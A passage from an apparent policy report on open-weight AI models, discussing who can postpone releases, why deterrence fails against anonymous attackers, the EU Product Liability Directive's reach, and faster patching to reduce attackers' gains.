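No agreement can recall weights that people have already copied. Every test before publication therefore needs a rule, set in advance, for who can postpone the release, on what evidence and for how long. Tests after publication need a list of people who can ship a fix, screen an order or close an account. Without those arrangements, *R* includes the time spent working out who should act.

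### Deterring people nobody can identify

Deterrence is weak against anonymous users, and a simple calculation gives an idea of how weak. Suppose an attacker gains *G* by escaping and loses *S* if caught, with probability *p*. The attack looks worthwhile unless

*pS* ≥ (1 − *p*)*G*.

With a 20 percent chance of being caught, the loss has to be only four times the gain to deter someone, but with a 1 percent chance it has to be 99 times the gain. Someone who acts from ideology or despair may not make this calculation.

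Testing models more often does almost nothing to raise *p*, because tests show what a model can do, not who is using it. Ordinary police work can raise it, since investigators may catch a thief through a payment or a careless login without learning which model the thief used. State-backed groups are a partial exception, because a government that fears retaliation may restrain them if others can trace the attack.

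Deterrence works better on identifiable organisations with assets and customers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which makes companies liable for defective software they supply commercially, even without proof of fault. That could encourage hosting companies and sellers of modified models to test the models properly. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it usually wouldn't apply to a hobbyist who shares a modified model for free.

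Defenders can also discourage attacks by making them less likely to succeed. If browser fixes reached users within 12 hours, an attacker who spent $1,000 on an exploit would often have no vulnerable browsers left to attack. That would reduce *G* for all attackers, including those investigators never identify.
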